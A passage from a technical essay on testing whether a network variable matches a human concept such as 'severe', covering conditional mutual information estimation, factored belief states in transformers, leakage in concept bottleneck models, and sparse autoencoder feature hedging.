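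These corrections help test whether exact severity screens off fever from rash, but they are unsuitable for measuring the dependence that remains between the two symptoms given the doctor's category, because they remove the effect of coarseness that the tester wants to measure.

### Estimating the dependence in bits

Conditional mutual information detects dependence that correlations miss, but it is harder to estimate, and estimates from small samples are often badly biased. The simplest method replaces each probability in the formula with the observed proportion. *Markov Chain Order estimation with Conditional Mutual Information* (2013) explains that this underestimates entropies and overestimates conditional mutual information. If A, B and C have a, b and c categories and there are N cases, substituting its approximation for the entropy bias gives an upward bias of about

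0.72 × c(a − 1)(b − 1) / N bits.

With 1,000 cases and three yes-or-no variables, this bias is only 0.0014 bits. With five categories per variable, it is 0.058 bits, about equal to the dependence that remains after conditioning on the two-category version of severity. Variables that are exactly independent given C would then appear to fail any strict tolerance. If C consists of ten yes-or-no features of a network, it has 1,024 possible states, and the bias for two yes-or-no signs is still 0.007 bits with 100,000 cases.

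The tester can subtract this approximate bias, or estimate it by shuffling A within each category of C and averaging the results. Using the same cases and the same number of categories for a candidate and a human label also helps when comparing them, because it makes their biases similar.

For continuous variables, *nearest-neighbour* estimators avoid bins by examining how closely the data points cluster, but they are also biased. *Nearest-Neighbours Estimators for Conditional Mutual Information* (2024) reports that its basic estimator shows some dependence between the two ends of a chain given the middle variable, although the true value is zero. The paper also derives a correction. The estimator in *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) converges to the right answer as data accumulate, but with many dimensions and a fixed number of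 cases it is biased towards zero. An upward bias may lead the tester to reject a good candidate, but a bias towards zero is worse in an equivalence test because it can lead the tester to certify a candidate that leaves a great deal of dependence.

*CCMI* (2019) notes that the number of samples nearest-neighbour methods need can grow exponentially with the mutual information, and uses classifiers instead. A classifier learns to distinguish real cases from ones whose values were shuffled to break their connection, and the better it does, the stronger the dependence. This works better in high dimensions, but a poorly trained classifier will miss dependence. The tester can check for this by adding a known amount of dependence to the data and seeing whether the method recovers it. The simplest way to avoid the problems of high dimensions is to test a candidate that is a single number, such as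 a weighted sum of activations, rather than conditioning on hundreds of activations at once.

Theory is also of limited help in choosing a sample size. *Near-Optimal Learning of Tree-Structured Distributions by Chow-Liu* (2020) proves that we can distinguish a conditional mutual information of zero from one of at least ε with a number of cases proportional to k³/ε, apart from logarithmic factors, where k is the number of values each variable can take. Doubling k thus multiplies this number by at least eight. But someone testing a coarse concept has to distinguish a small dependence from a larger one. *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information* (2025) calls this the tolerant version of the problem and describes it as unexplored, to the best of its authors' knowledge.

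## Checking whether a trained network keeps or drops the residual dependence

So far, the network has only supplied a value of the candidate variable for each patient, while fever and rash came from the records. A tester may also look for the independence inside the network, for example by checking whether it stores its estimates of two quantities separately. The result is harder to interpret, because a network can represent two quantities as independent when they are dependent in its training data. Separate estimates take up far fewer dimensions than a joint estimate and may be almost as accurate, so a network may learn a small residual dependence only late in training, or never.

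### Joint and factored representations

A language model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. The best prediction often depends on a *hidden state*, something that isn't in the text, such as who is speaking. The model then needs a *belief state*, the probability of each possible hidden state given the tokens so far.

Suppose there are two hidden factors, A and B, each either on or off. A *joint representation* holds the probabilities of all four combinations, which takes three numbers because the probabilities add up to one. A *factored representation* holds only the probability that A is on and the probability that B is on, each in its own direction among the activations. For N factors with d₁, …, d_N states, the number of dimensions is

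- joint: d₁ × d₂ × … × d_N − 1
- factored: (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1).

We can rebuild the four joint probabilities from the two separate ones only if A and B are independent given the tokens. Otherwise, the factored form loses their mutual information given those tokens. Averaged over all token sequences, this loss is I(A; B | tokens), the residual dependence given everything the model has read.

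To update a belief state after a new token, we multiply the probability of each combination of A and B by the probability that it would produce that token, then rescale. If A and B were independent before the update and the probability of the token has the form f(a) × g(b), they remain independent. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, prove a version of this for hidden states that change over time. Their proof requires each factor to change independently of the others once we know the token.

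This condition is easy to break. Suppose a clinic records two unrelated yes-or-no findings as a single code with four values, and each finding is present in half of patients. If the clerk always enters the right code, reading it creates no dependence between the findings. Now suppose that 20% of the time the clerk enters one of the four codes at random. After we read the code for "both present", the probability that both findings are present is 0.85, and each of the other three combinations has probability 0.05. Each finding alone has probability 0.90, but if the first turns out to be absent, the code must have been random, and the probability of the second drops to 0.50. The dependence is 0.09 bits, and a representation that stores only the two individual probabilities of 0.90 loses it.

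The probability of the code is now a sum of two terms, one for a correct entry and one for a random entry, and a sum of products usually can't be written as a single product. Fever and rash remain dependent given "severe" for the same reason, because that label averages over many exact severities.

### Five hidden processes in one stream of tokens

To test which form networks learn, Shai and colleagues generated data from five hidden processes. Three have three hidden states each and emit one of three symbols at every step. The other two imitate a quantum bit and emit one of four symbols. The five symbols at each step determine a single token, so there are 3³ × 4² = 432 possible tokens, plus one that marks the start of a sequence. The network receives only the token's number, which doesn't indicate whether two tokens share a symbol.

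Describing the belief about each of the five processes takes two numbers, so the factored form needs 10 dimensions, while the joint form needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242. Shai and colleagues trained small *transformers*, the type of network used in most language models, and counted the principal components needed to account for 95% of the variance in the activations. By this measure, exact factored beliefs would need 10 components and exact joint beliefs would need 135.

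When the five processes were independent, the count started at about 100, fell below 10 early in training and settled at 11. Networks with 480 activations per layer, enough to hold the joint form, gave similar results. To test whether each process has its own directions, which a low count doesn't show, Shai and colleagues also varied one process at a time while holding the other four fixed. The separate counts of directions that responded to each process added up to 14, and the pooled count was 12, so the directions overlapped only slightly.

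Recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a summary forward, also factored, but less sharply. A simple recurrent network with 32 activations needed about 10 components, and one with 64 needed about 16. An LSTM, a more elaborate recurrent network, used more components than a simple one of the same size. Even a simple recurrent network with 256 activations, enough to represent the joint form, was closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

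In a second experiment, the processes formed a chain, and the symbols from earlier processes changed how later ones behaved. This made the processes dependent, but each token revealed all five symbols, so the beliefs about each process could still be updated separately. The transformer again used about 10 dimensions.

The chain also shows why perpendicular directions are not evidence of independence. A network's estimates for two processes can lie in perpendicular directions and still rise and fall together across sequences, just as height and weight are correlated although we plot them on perpendicular axes. *Orthogonal JEPA* (2026), a study of networks trained to have perpendicular directions, states that this geometry does not by itself imply statistical independence. But *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) treats nearly perpendicular directions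 as confirming "structural independence". The study fitted probes for six properties in five language models and found that the average absolute cosine between probe directions was below 0.06, where zero means perpendicular. Random directions in a 5,000-dimensional space would average about 0.01, so directions are nearly perpendicular by default. The study also found that one shared direction accounted for 68–97% of the variance in the underlying activation differences, which suggests that the six properties have a good deal in common.

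### Breaking the independence

Shai and colleagues then replaced each token with a random one with probability ε, using eight values of ε from 0 to 0.5. At every value, the number of dimensions fell to about 10 within hundreds of training steps. When ε was 0.05 or less, the number stayed close to the result without noise. When ε was 0.1 or more, it gradually rose as the network's predictions improved, but even at 0.5 the network finished closer to the factored form than to the joint one.

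A tester would therefore find five separate factors in one of the noisier networks early in training and signs of dependence between them later, even though the data did not change.

Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have an *inductive bias* towards factoring, a tendency to learn the factored form even when another would predict better. The later expansion supports part of this, since it suggests that the networks had been missing something useful. The early collapse is weaker evidence, because networks often collapse early in training for other reasons. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) found that within a few training steps, the Pythia language models' activations for different tokens became nearly parallel, with average cosines rising from 0.4–0.65 to above 0.9. A count that falls from 100 to a handful and then recovers will pass through 10 even if the network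 isn't factoring.

We should also expect a network to learn weak dependencies last, because they can improve its predictions only slightly. Replacing a joint belief with the product of the separate beliefs makes the next prediction worse by at most the mutual information between the factors, because calculating a prediction from a belief cannot increase the KL divergence. If five grades of severity leave about 0.01 bits of mutual information between fever and rash, learning that dependence can improve a prediction by at most about 0.01 bits. Early in training, the network can improve its predictions much more by getting each factor right separately.

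### Where a dependence can go unnoticed

Hiding some of the data also breaks factoring. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two simulated agents that respond to each other's symbols. An observer who sees both agents' symbols can track each agent separately, but one who sees only the first agent's symbols has to average over what the second might have emitted, which makes the beliefs about the two agents dependent. In the paper's example, representing exact beliefs takes 8 dimensions with full observation and about 22 when either agent's symbols are hidden.

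Ehrlich and colleagues generated five versions of this system and trained three transformers on each, one with both agents visible and two with a different agent hidden in each. All 15 networks came within about 0.006 bits of the best possible prediction. The table gives the average number of principal components the networks used.

| Share of variance covered | Both agents visible | Second agent hidden | First agent hidden |
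|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.8 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| 95% | 16.0 | 28.0 | 26.6 |
| 99% | 44.8 | 61.6 | 57.8 |

Hiding an agent increased the number of components needed to explain 95% of the variance in all ten comparisons, but the difference almost disappeared at 80%. The extra structure lies in directions along which the activations vary little, so a tester who kept only the largest components would have concluded that these networks treated the agents as independent. Even the 95% level isn't safe in general, because a weaker dependence could be in the remaining 5%. The counts are also only a rough measure of the beliefs themselves, since the networks with full observation used 16 components where 8 would do.

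With synthetic data, a tester can look for the dependence directly. For each sequence, we calculate

P(a, b | tokens) − P(a | tokens) × P(b | tokens),

and check whether a probe can predict this difference from the activations better than from the two separate probabilities alone. The comparison matters because the difference may be partly predictable from the separate probabilities. For the clinic's codes it is 0.85 − 0.81 = 0.04 when the code is "both present", and anyone who knew the clerk's error rate could work that out from the two 0.90s.

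### Interpreting an independence found in a network

With real patients we don't know the exact beliefs, but we can compare the network's predictions with the records. Suppose a network predicts a child's fever from the rest of the record, and then the rash from that and the fever. We can have it generate both signs for each severe case and measure the dependence between the two. If fever and rash share 0.057 bits given "severe" in the real records but 0.01 in the generated ones, the network has dropped most of the dependence. Its agreement with the doctor's graph then comes from a simplification, and is weak evidence about whether the disease works as she says.

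This problem affects tests that take fever and rash from the network. If a test takes them from the records instead, they will tend to be more dependent given the candidate when the network has failed to represent part of their common cause, and the test can detect the extra dependence.

A bias towards factoring would also make a pass less informative, because networks that tend to separate any two quantities will satisfy many believed independencies without containing the concept that is supposed to explain them. A sensible control is a pair of signs that remain clearly dependent given severity, such as fever and pulse rate. If the network treats those as independent too, then the fact that it treats fever and rash as independent is poor evidence that it represents severity.

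The tester should also record the network's stage of training and, if saved copies exist, repeat the test at several stages. An independence that weakens as predictions improve was probably a simplification. One that persists is harder to interpret, because training may have stopped too early for the network to learn a small dependence. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) found that representations in the Pythia and OLMo 2 models went through a short initial phase, then expanded into many directions and later compressed into fewer. These phases do not show whether the models were factoring, but they are a reason not to assume that the final network resembles an earlier copy.

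### Evidence from large language models

Shai and colleagues' main transformers had four layers and read sequences of eight tokens, and sequences of 33 and 101 tokens gave similar results. The data were synthetic, with factors of equal size and a known structure. The belief about each process corresponded exactly to a prediction of its next symbol, so the experiments can't distinguish a network that tracks hidden states from one that only tracks separate predictions.

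Later work has found belief states in much larger models. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models long sequences of letters generated by hidden processes. Linear probes recovered the correct belief states, explaining 83–99% of their variance at the best layer, and replacing the belief in the activations usually shifted the model's predictions accordingly. Each sequence came from a single process, and Balcells and colleagues leave combinations of processes to future work.

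Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for belief states without knowing the hidden processes in advance. The method recovered all five factors in a small transformer like Shai and colleagues', explaining 61% of their variance on average. In Gemma-2-9B, a language model trained on ordinary text, it produced 13 candidate groups of features. Five passed a test of whether the group predicted the next token better than its best single feature, and only one of those also gave encouraging results when Levinson intervened on it. This is preliminary evidence that the model contains such belief states, but we cannot conclude from it whether the model keeps the dependence between them.

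*Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (Zhang and Marin-Llobet, 2026) is the most direct test of factoring in pretrained models. Its test documents switch between English and German every three sentences and between two topics every four. A reader could keep two timers, counting the sentences since the last change of language and since the last change of topic. Probes could read both timers from the activations of all ten models tested, although the topic timer's signal was much weaker.

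Zhang and Marin-Llobet then removed the two-dimensional plane most closely associated with one timer and trained new probes on what was left. Removing the language timer's own plane eliminated 84% of the probes' above-chance accuracy for that timer, while removing the topic timer's plane eliminated 1.6%. For the topic timer, removing its own plane eliminated 57%, and removing the language timer's plane eliminated 2.8%. However, the smallest angle between the planes averaged 54 degrees, compared with 80 for unrelated planes, and each plane contained some information about the other timer.

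They also checked whether the average activation for each of the nine combinations of timer values was the sum of one contribution from each timer. Interactions between the timers accounted for 10% of the variation among these averages. If the contributions were purely additive, sampling error would produce about 5%, and shuffling the labels produced about 50%. So the models stored the timers mostly, but not entirely, separately.

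It is less clear whether the models use these representations. In 94% of cases, shifting the activations within a timer's plane changed the value that a probe read. But when Zhang and Marin-Llobet shifted the language timer from one sentence to two, this affected the model's choice between English and German no more consistently than an equally large shift in the topic timer's plane did. Ehrlich and colleagues had much more success in most of their small transformers, where replacing the belief about one agent moved the predictions about 98% of the way to the correct new values. Their method worked poorly with one type of process, and in one case it moved the predictions further from the target.

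The language and topic schedules were independent by design, so these models had no dependence between them to drop. The text also shows each change as it happens, and the beliefs of a reader who is certain of both timers factor automatically. To test whether a large language model drops a real dependence, researchers would need documents with two hidden variables that remain uncertain and dependent given the text. They could garble some of the cues, as the clerk garbled the codes, and check whether the model's predictions about one variable change correctly when the text reveals the other.

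## Telling a coarse label from leaked information in concept-based models

The networks discussed so far learned their own representations, but designers can also build named concepts into a network. A *concept bottleneck model*, as Koh and colleagues proposed it in 2020, predicts in two stages. The first stage takes an input X, such as a patient's record, and estimates whether each concept on a list applies. The second stage predicts an outcome Y, such as whether the patient will need intensive care, from those estimates alone. People supply the correct concepts C for the training cases. A doctor can read the estimates as reasons for the prediction, or *intervene* by correcting an estimate and having the model predict again.

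Predicting an outcome Y from human concept labels C loses nothing if Y is independent of the full record X given C, so that I(X; Y | C) = 0. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez call this the Markovian assumption in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*. It fails when the labels are too coarse to contain everything in X that bears on Y. *Leakage* is a separate problem, in which the model's version of the concepts, R, contains information that the labels don't. I(R; Y | C) measures how much of that information concerns Y. A tester needs both quantities to distinguish a shortcoming of the labels from leakage in the model.

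### What a merged grade leaves out

Suppose a third of patients are mildly ill, a third seriously ill and a third critically ill, and their chances of needing intensive care are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 respectively. Doctors merge the upper two grades into one label, "severe". The record contains each patient's grade but no other information about whether the patient will need intensive care.

Severe patients have an average chance of 0.6, which leaves 0.971 bits of uncertainty about the outcome. Knowing the exact grade lowers this to 0.846 bits on average. The difference of 0.125 bits applies only to the two thirds of patients who are severe, so the merged label misses an average of 0.083 bits per patient. In total, the grade gives 0.267 bits about the outcome and the label gives 0.184. Havasi and colleagues define a *completeness score* as the share of the available information that the concepts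 capture, which here is 69%.

A model can recover the missing 0.083 bits without mislabelling anyone. Most concept bottleneck models pass on a *soft* score, the estimated probability that the concept applies. If the score for "severe" is 0.01 for mild patients, 0.98 for serious ones and 0.99 for critical ones, rounding it always gives the right label, but the second stage can still distinguish serious patients from critical ones. Scoring the serious patients 0.98 instead of 0.99 increases the usual training penalty for concept errors by an average of 0.005 bits per patient. The penalty for outcome errors can fall by 0.083 bits, about seventeen times as much, so training that weights the two penalties equally favours the leaky score.

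| Human label | Model's score | I(X; Y \| C) | I(R; Y \| C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild or severe | Same for serious and critical patients | 0.083 | 0 |
| Mild or severe | Separates serious from critical | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Mild or severe | Separates them with 10% errors | 0.083 | 0.052 |
| All three grades | Separates serious from critical | 0 | 0 |

The same score leaks information about the outcome when doctors use two grades but not when they use three. Because the model computes R from X, I(R; Y | C) cannot exceed I(X; Y | C), so the coarseness of the labels limits how much can leak. Before trying to repair the model, a tester who finds leakage should therefore ask whether doctors could record a finer label.

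### How researchers discovered leakage

Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) reported that concept scores carried extra information when the two stages were trained together. They suggested training the first stage separately, so that its training would not reward encoding the outcome. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found that this was not enough. They removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digits and trained a network to score two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". Both labels were always "no", so they gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even. A second network, given only the two scores, still classified digits as odd or even with 69% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The scores must therefore have contained at least 0.11 bits of information about parity.

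The information leaked through the classifier's probability score for "four". That score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and other digits, so it varies with the image's shape even among images classified as not fours. The score had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone predicted with 86% accuracy whether a digit was odd or even.

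In another experiment, the outcome was whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, and the labelled concepts were the signs of the first two. When those signs disagree, which happens half the time, the outcome depends on the third number, so the labels leave half a bit of uncertainty about the outcome. Mahinpei and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. A network given the true labels achieved 0.875, the best possible with those labels. A concept bottleneck model whose two stages were trained together achieved 0.999. Either of its concept scores could predict the sign of the third number with an AUC of about 0.75.

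Giving the model a spare unit for the missing concept did not solve the problem, because the unit did not consistently learn that concept. Making the concept representations uncorrelated also failed, because they remained statistically dependent.

Passing on only yes-or-no answers, or *hard* concepts, reduces leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts were irrelevant to the outcome. Models with soft scores still predicted the outcome accurately, while accuracy with hard concepts fell to about 50%, as it should. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together carry a lot of information about the input.

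Havasi and colleagues trained models to recognise 200 bird species from photographs using 112 concepts, such as wing colour. When concept errors counted a hundredth as much as species errors in training, a soft model, which predicts species from concept scores, named the right species for 82.1% of photographs but got all the concepts right for 0.1%. Correcting the concepts did not fix its species predictions, because the corrections erased the species information those scores carried.

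Measuring I(R; Y | C) would not have detected this failure. The bird concepts were complete, meaning they already contained all the information in the photographs about the species, so no score could add any. A tester should therefore report concept accuracy alongside leakage.

Havasi and colleagues improved hard models by predicting the concepts one after another, with each prediction using the earlier ones. This raised the share of photographs with every concept correct from 68.0% to 81.4%, with 81.7% accuracy on species. For incomplete concept lists, they added a *side channel* of unlabelled concepts that users can switch off. They also ran tests on hospital data from 17,289 patients. The outcome was a warning score that adds three points for severe low blood pressure and one for a mild fever. The concepts kept these grades of severity separate and were complete, and removing groups of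 them lowered the completeness score.

### Measuring leakage

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) estimates I(R; Y | C) by training two classifiers. One predicts the outcome from the true concepts, and the other uses both the true concepts and the model's scores. The estimated leakage is how much adding the scores reduces the average prediction error (log-loss). In artificial data with 30 levels of built-in leakage, the estimates fell as the leakage fell in nearly all settings. Gradient-boosted decision trees gave the steadiest results.

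Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity. An imperfect classifier can do worse when it has more inputs, so the estimated difference can fall below zero. Before testing for a leak as small as the 0.083 bits in the severity example, the tester should check the method on scores that contain no leakage.

Another approach compares how much the model's concept reveals about the outcome with how much the true label reveals. This is easier to calculate for one concept at a time, but it can hide leakage, because

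I(R; Y) − I(C; Y) = I(R; Y | C) − I(C; Y | R).

The last term is the information the model loses by representing the concept badly. Suppose a score separates critical patients from everyone else but confuses serious patients with mild ones. It leaks 0.083 bits about the outcome and loses 0.061 bits that the label contained, so the comparison gives an excess of only 0.022 bits.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied this kind of comparison to four designs, with one training run each. The ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052, and a version with probabilistic concepts scored 0.108. The concepts in ECBM, an energy-based design, leaked almost nothing (0.002) because it predicted the outcome from the image rather than from its concepts. A low score is therefore not evidence that a model uses its concepts to make predictions.

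The benchmark also measured *interconcept leakage*, the extent to which two predicted concepts reveal more about each other than their true values do. This comparison is sensible for coarse concepts because it does not penalise a model for dependence that the human labels already have. The ordinary model scored 0.012, and ECBM scored zero.

### Removing leakage or keeping it separate

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that training usually requires a concept score to contain the concept but never excludes other information. Their *minimal* model adds a small network that predicts the score from the true label, and a penalty for any difference between the prediction and the score. In the severity example, the penalty would push all "severe" patients towards the same score.

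The penalty applies to I(R; X | C), which is all the information the score contains about the record beyond the label. This is stricter than removing only information about the outcome. A score that separates serious from critical patients contains 0.67 bits about the record beyond "severe", but only 0.083 of those bits concern intensive care. In a data set of simple three-dimensional scenes, ordinary models' scores removed 21% of the uncertainty about the viewing angle, which was irrelevant to the task, while the minimal models' scores removed none.

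Almudévar and colleagues also withheld some factors relevant to the outcome. The table compares ordinary models with minimal models trained with the strongest penalty. *Leakage* here is the average share of the uncertainty about the withheld factors that the representation removes once the labelled concepts are known.

| Data | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, minimal | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, minimal |
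|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (robot scenes) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (simple scenes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday images) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

In the first two data sets, the labelled concepts carry little information about the outcome, so the ordinary models' near-perfect accuracy came mostly from leakage. The results for everyday images are less encouraging, since the penalty lowered accuracy by three percentage points and removed hardly any leakage. Concept accuracy changed little in any data set, so a tester could not have used it to identify which models leaked.

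Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, objects to treating leakage as a defect in itself, because concept lists are nearly always incomplete and a model that strictly excludes other information may be too inaccurate to use. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if the representation retains what the input reveals about the outcome beyond the labels and keeps each concept's information in a separate part that changes when someone intervenes. In the severity example, one number would record whether the patient is severely ill and another would record the finer grade.

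To encourage this separation, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training penalty for errors the model makes when given the correct concepts. In a test with only 22 of the bird concepts, a model with 500 extra unlabelled units reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a model designed not to leak. The two predicted the concepts about equally well, and correcting concepts improved the leaky model's predictions. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the other model was with all 22 concepts corrected, so the extra units must have supplied information the concepts lacked.

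Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species. The two models shared 4.3 of the five on average, about as many as two non-leaky models trained from different random starting points. Without the new penalty, the overlap was 2.0. This suggests that the leaky model uses the named concepts much as the non-leaky one does, but we can infer little from the five largest weights about the combined effect of hundreds of smaller ones. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the user still gets only a partial explanation, but replies that a non-leaky model with an incomplete list of concepts cannot fully explain the outcome either.

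The disagreement is mostly about what people want from the model. A clinic that needs accurate predictions may accept a representation that also carries the finer grade. Someone testing whether a variable means "severe" should examine only the part of the representation assigned to that concept. If that part stores the finer grade, the variable does not match the two-grade label, even if the extra detail is useful.

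### When a person can transfer a name

Even a variable without leakage can be impossible for a person to interpret. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, describe someone with a set of knobs, each of which controls one named property of an object, such as its size or colour. She turns the knobs and watches the machine's variables. If turning "size" changes a variable in a way she can follow, she can transfer the name to that variable. Marconato and colleagues say that a machine's concepts are *aligned* with hers if they meet two conditions:

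- each machine variable depends on only one of her concepts, so it stays the same when the others change and that one does not
- the variable's average value always rises, or always falls, as that concept increases.

The first condition is called *disentanglement*. On its own, it allows a variable that depends only on temperature but assigns its values in a scrambled order, with 10°C between 80°C and 35°C. A person could not tell from a rise in the variable whether the object had become hotter or colder. A test of conditional independence cannot detect the scrambling either, because relabelling a variable's values one for one leaves all its mutual informations unchanged. A tester should therefore also plot the candidate against the human concept.

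Whether a score is aligned also depends on how detailed the human concept is. The scores of 0.01, 0.98 and 0.99 rise with each grade of severity, so they are aligned with the three-grade concept, but they fail the first condition for the two-grade concept because the score can change while "severe" stays the same. A doctor who ticks a box marked "severe" may still think in three grades. If she does, the model's score matches her concept better than the box does.

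Several metrics give rough estimates of alignment. *GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022) uses DCI, which fits a linear regression from the machine's variables to each human concept and checks how widely the weights are spread. Almudévar and colleagues compared three metrics with the amount of withheld information that different models retained. Across the five data sets, the rank correlations for disentanglement ranged in size from 0.43 to 0.99. They were more consistent, from 0.71 to 0.95, for CKA, which checks whether cases with similar concept labels have similar representations. For the third metric, the Oracle Information Score, they ranged from 0.66 to 0.90. This score penalises machine variables only for being more strongly related than the human concepts are, so it also allows for dependence between coarse concepts. Each comparison involved fewer than ten models, so these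 differences are only suggestive.

Marconato and colleagues (2023) prove that aligned concepts do not leak. To measure leakage, they choose an outcome that depends only on properties the concepts should exclude, vary those properties independently, and see how well the concepts predict the outcome. For example, a network may learn the shape and size of figures that always appear in the centre of an image. If its two concepts can later distinguish figures near opposite corners, information about position has leaked into them. *GlanceNets* treats such leaks as a failure on unfamiliar inputs and tries to detect and reject those inputs.

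Concepts can contain information about the excluded properties even when measured leakage is zero. For example, a severity score could record which ward a patient was on, and the measure would show no leakage if the ward made no difference to the outcome. The 2023 paper also argues that zero leakage rules out such information, but it uses the data-processing inequality in the wrong direction. To rule out this extra information, a tester has to try several outcomes or estimate I(R; X | C) directly.

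### Concepts that influence one another

Many human concepts cannot be varied independently of one another. For example, heating a piece of metal can change its colour. Marconato and colleagues extend alignment to such cases by grouping variables into blocks. A machine might record the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and those two variables would form one block.

If the machine's variables are aligned, heating the metal changes both the temperature variables and the colour variable, but painting it changes only the colour variable. If someone holds the metal's colour fixed, heating no longer affects the colour variable. The machine's temperature and colour variables are therefore correlated for the same reason as the real temperature and colour, and a tester who required them to be independent would reject a correct representation.

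Alignment describes how the machine's variables respond to changes in the world, but it does not guarantee that they respond to one another in the same way. A network may estimate temperature and colour separately from a photograph, so editing its temperature variable leaves its colour variable unchanged. Marconato and colleagues note that two systems can have aligned variables without sharing a causal structure. Sharing one requires *causal abstraction*, which means that interventions on the machine's variables have effects that correspond to those in the person's causal model. If editing one variable does not change another, the tester has learned something about how the network computes, but the variables may still represent the concepts they are named after.

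### Correlated concepts in sparse autoencoders

Much research on sparse autoencoders also aims to keep each concept's information in its own part of a representation. Correlations between concepts make this harder. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that an autoencoder merges parts of correlated features if it has fewer features than the network does. They find that the merging gets worse as the autoencoder gets narrower, and they expect both conditions, correlated features and too few autoencoder features, to hold in nearly all autoencoders trained on language models.

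The cause is that training rewards an autoencoder for reconstructing the network's activations accurately. Suppose a network represents high fever and extensive rash in two perpendicular directions, each with strength 1 when the sign is present. The autoencoder has one feature, which switches on exactly when there is a high fever, and it can add a constant to every reconstruction. To minimise the squared error, the feature has to point one unit in the fever direction and

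P(rash | fever) − P(rash | no fever)

units in the rash direction. If 60% of children with a high fever have an extensive rash, compared with 20% of the others, the second number is 0.4. Anyone who strengthens this feature to make the network represent a fever will also add some rash. If the two signs were independent, the second number would be zero. It would also be zero if the autoencoder had another feature for rash, because the fever feature would no longer need to help reconstruct it.

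Conditional independence affects where the rash component ends up. Suppose the network also represents severity, and the autoencoder has a feature for severity but still none for rash. If fever and rash are exactly independent given severity, the best reconstruction puts the whole rash component into the severity feature. If "severe" is a coarse category, some dependence remains, and a small rash component stays in the fever feature. In severe cases, the paediatrician thought a high fever made an extensive rash five percentage points more likely. If the same were true in mild cases, this component would be 0.05.

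Chanin and colleagues suspect that hedging is one of the main reasons sparse autoencoders consistently do worse than methods that use human labels. They use their analysis to propose an improved version of *matryoshka* autoencoders, which learn nested sets of features. Hedging probably doesn't explain every mixed feature, because *From Isolation to Entanglement* found mixing even between concepts that were not strongly correlated. A tester can look for hedging by training autoencoders of several widths on the same activations. If the rash component of the fever feature shrinks as the autoencoder gets wider, that component probably came from the autoencoder rather than from the network.

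## Deciding whether a candidate variable matches a human concept

With a written belief, an estimate of the dependence that the human concept leaves, a tolerance and some candidate variables, a tester can now try to decide whether any candidate matches the concept. A coarse concept leaves some dependence of its own, so accepting whichever candidate leaves the least dependence can miss an exact match.

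### The procedure

Suppose a hospital has a network trained on patient records, and a tester wants to know whether the network contains a variable that matches a paediatrician's category "severe". The full test has nine steps.

1. Write down the independencies people believe in, their source and the level of detail at which they hold.
2. Choose at least three effects of the concept, and set aside some records for the final test.
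3. Estimate how much dependence the human concept leaves between each pair of effects, from labelled records or by calculation.
4. Decide how far a candidate's figures may differ from the concept's.
5. Find candidates in the network, for instance with probes or sparse autoencoders.
6. On the records set aside, calculate the dependence that each candidate leaves between the same pairs, and compare it with the concept's.
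7. Check that separate groups of effects each reveal the candidate, that it agrees with reliable labels case by case, and that it carries no leaked information.
8. Change the candidate's value inside the network and see whether the outputs change as the human concept implies.
9. Repeat the checks on unfamiliar cases, especially ones where the people who supplied the labels were probably wrong.

An ordinary independence test would check in step 6 only whether the remaining dependence is small. The step also includes a comparison with the human concept because of cases like the following.

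### Three effects of one cause

Let A, B and D be a child's fever, rash and cough. As in the earlier example, each equals the exact severity Z plus its own independent noise. Z and the noise terms are all normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and "severe" means that Z is above zero. After conditioning on this category, any two signs still have a correlation of 0.27. The table compares the category with four candidate variables. The last column shows how often each variable, split at zero, agrees with "severe".

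| What we condition on | A and B | A and D | B and D | Agreement with "severe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Severe" (the sign of Z) | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 100% |
| Z itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| A copy of A | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 75% |
| The sum A + B + D | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 83% |
| The sign of A + B + D | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 83% |

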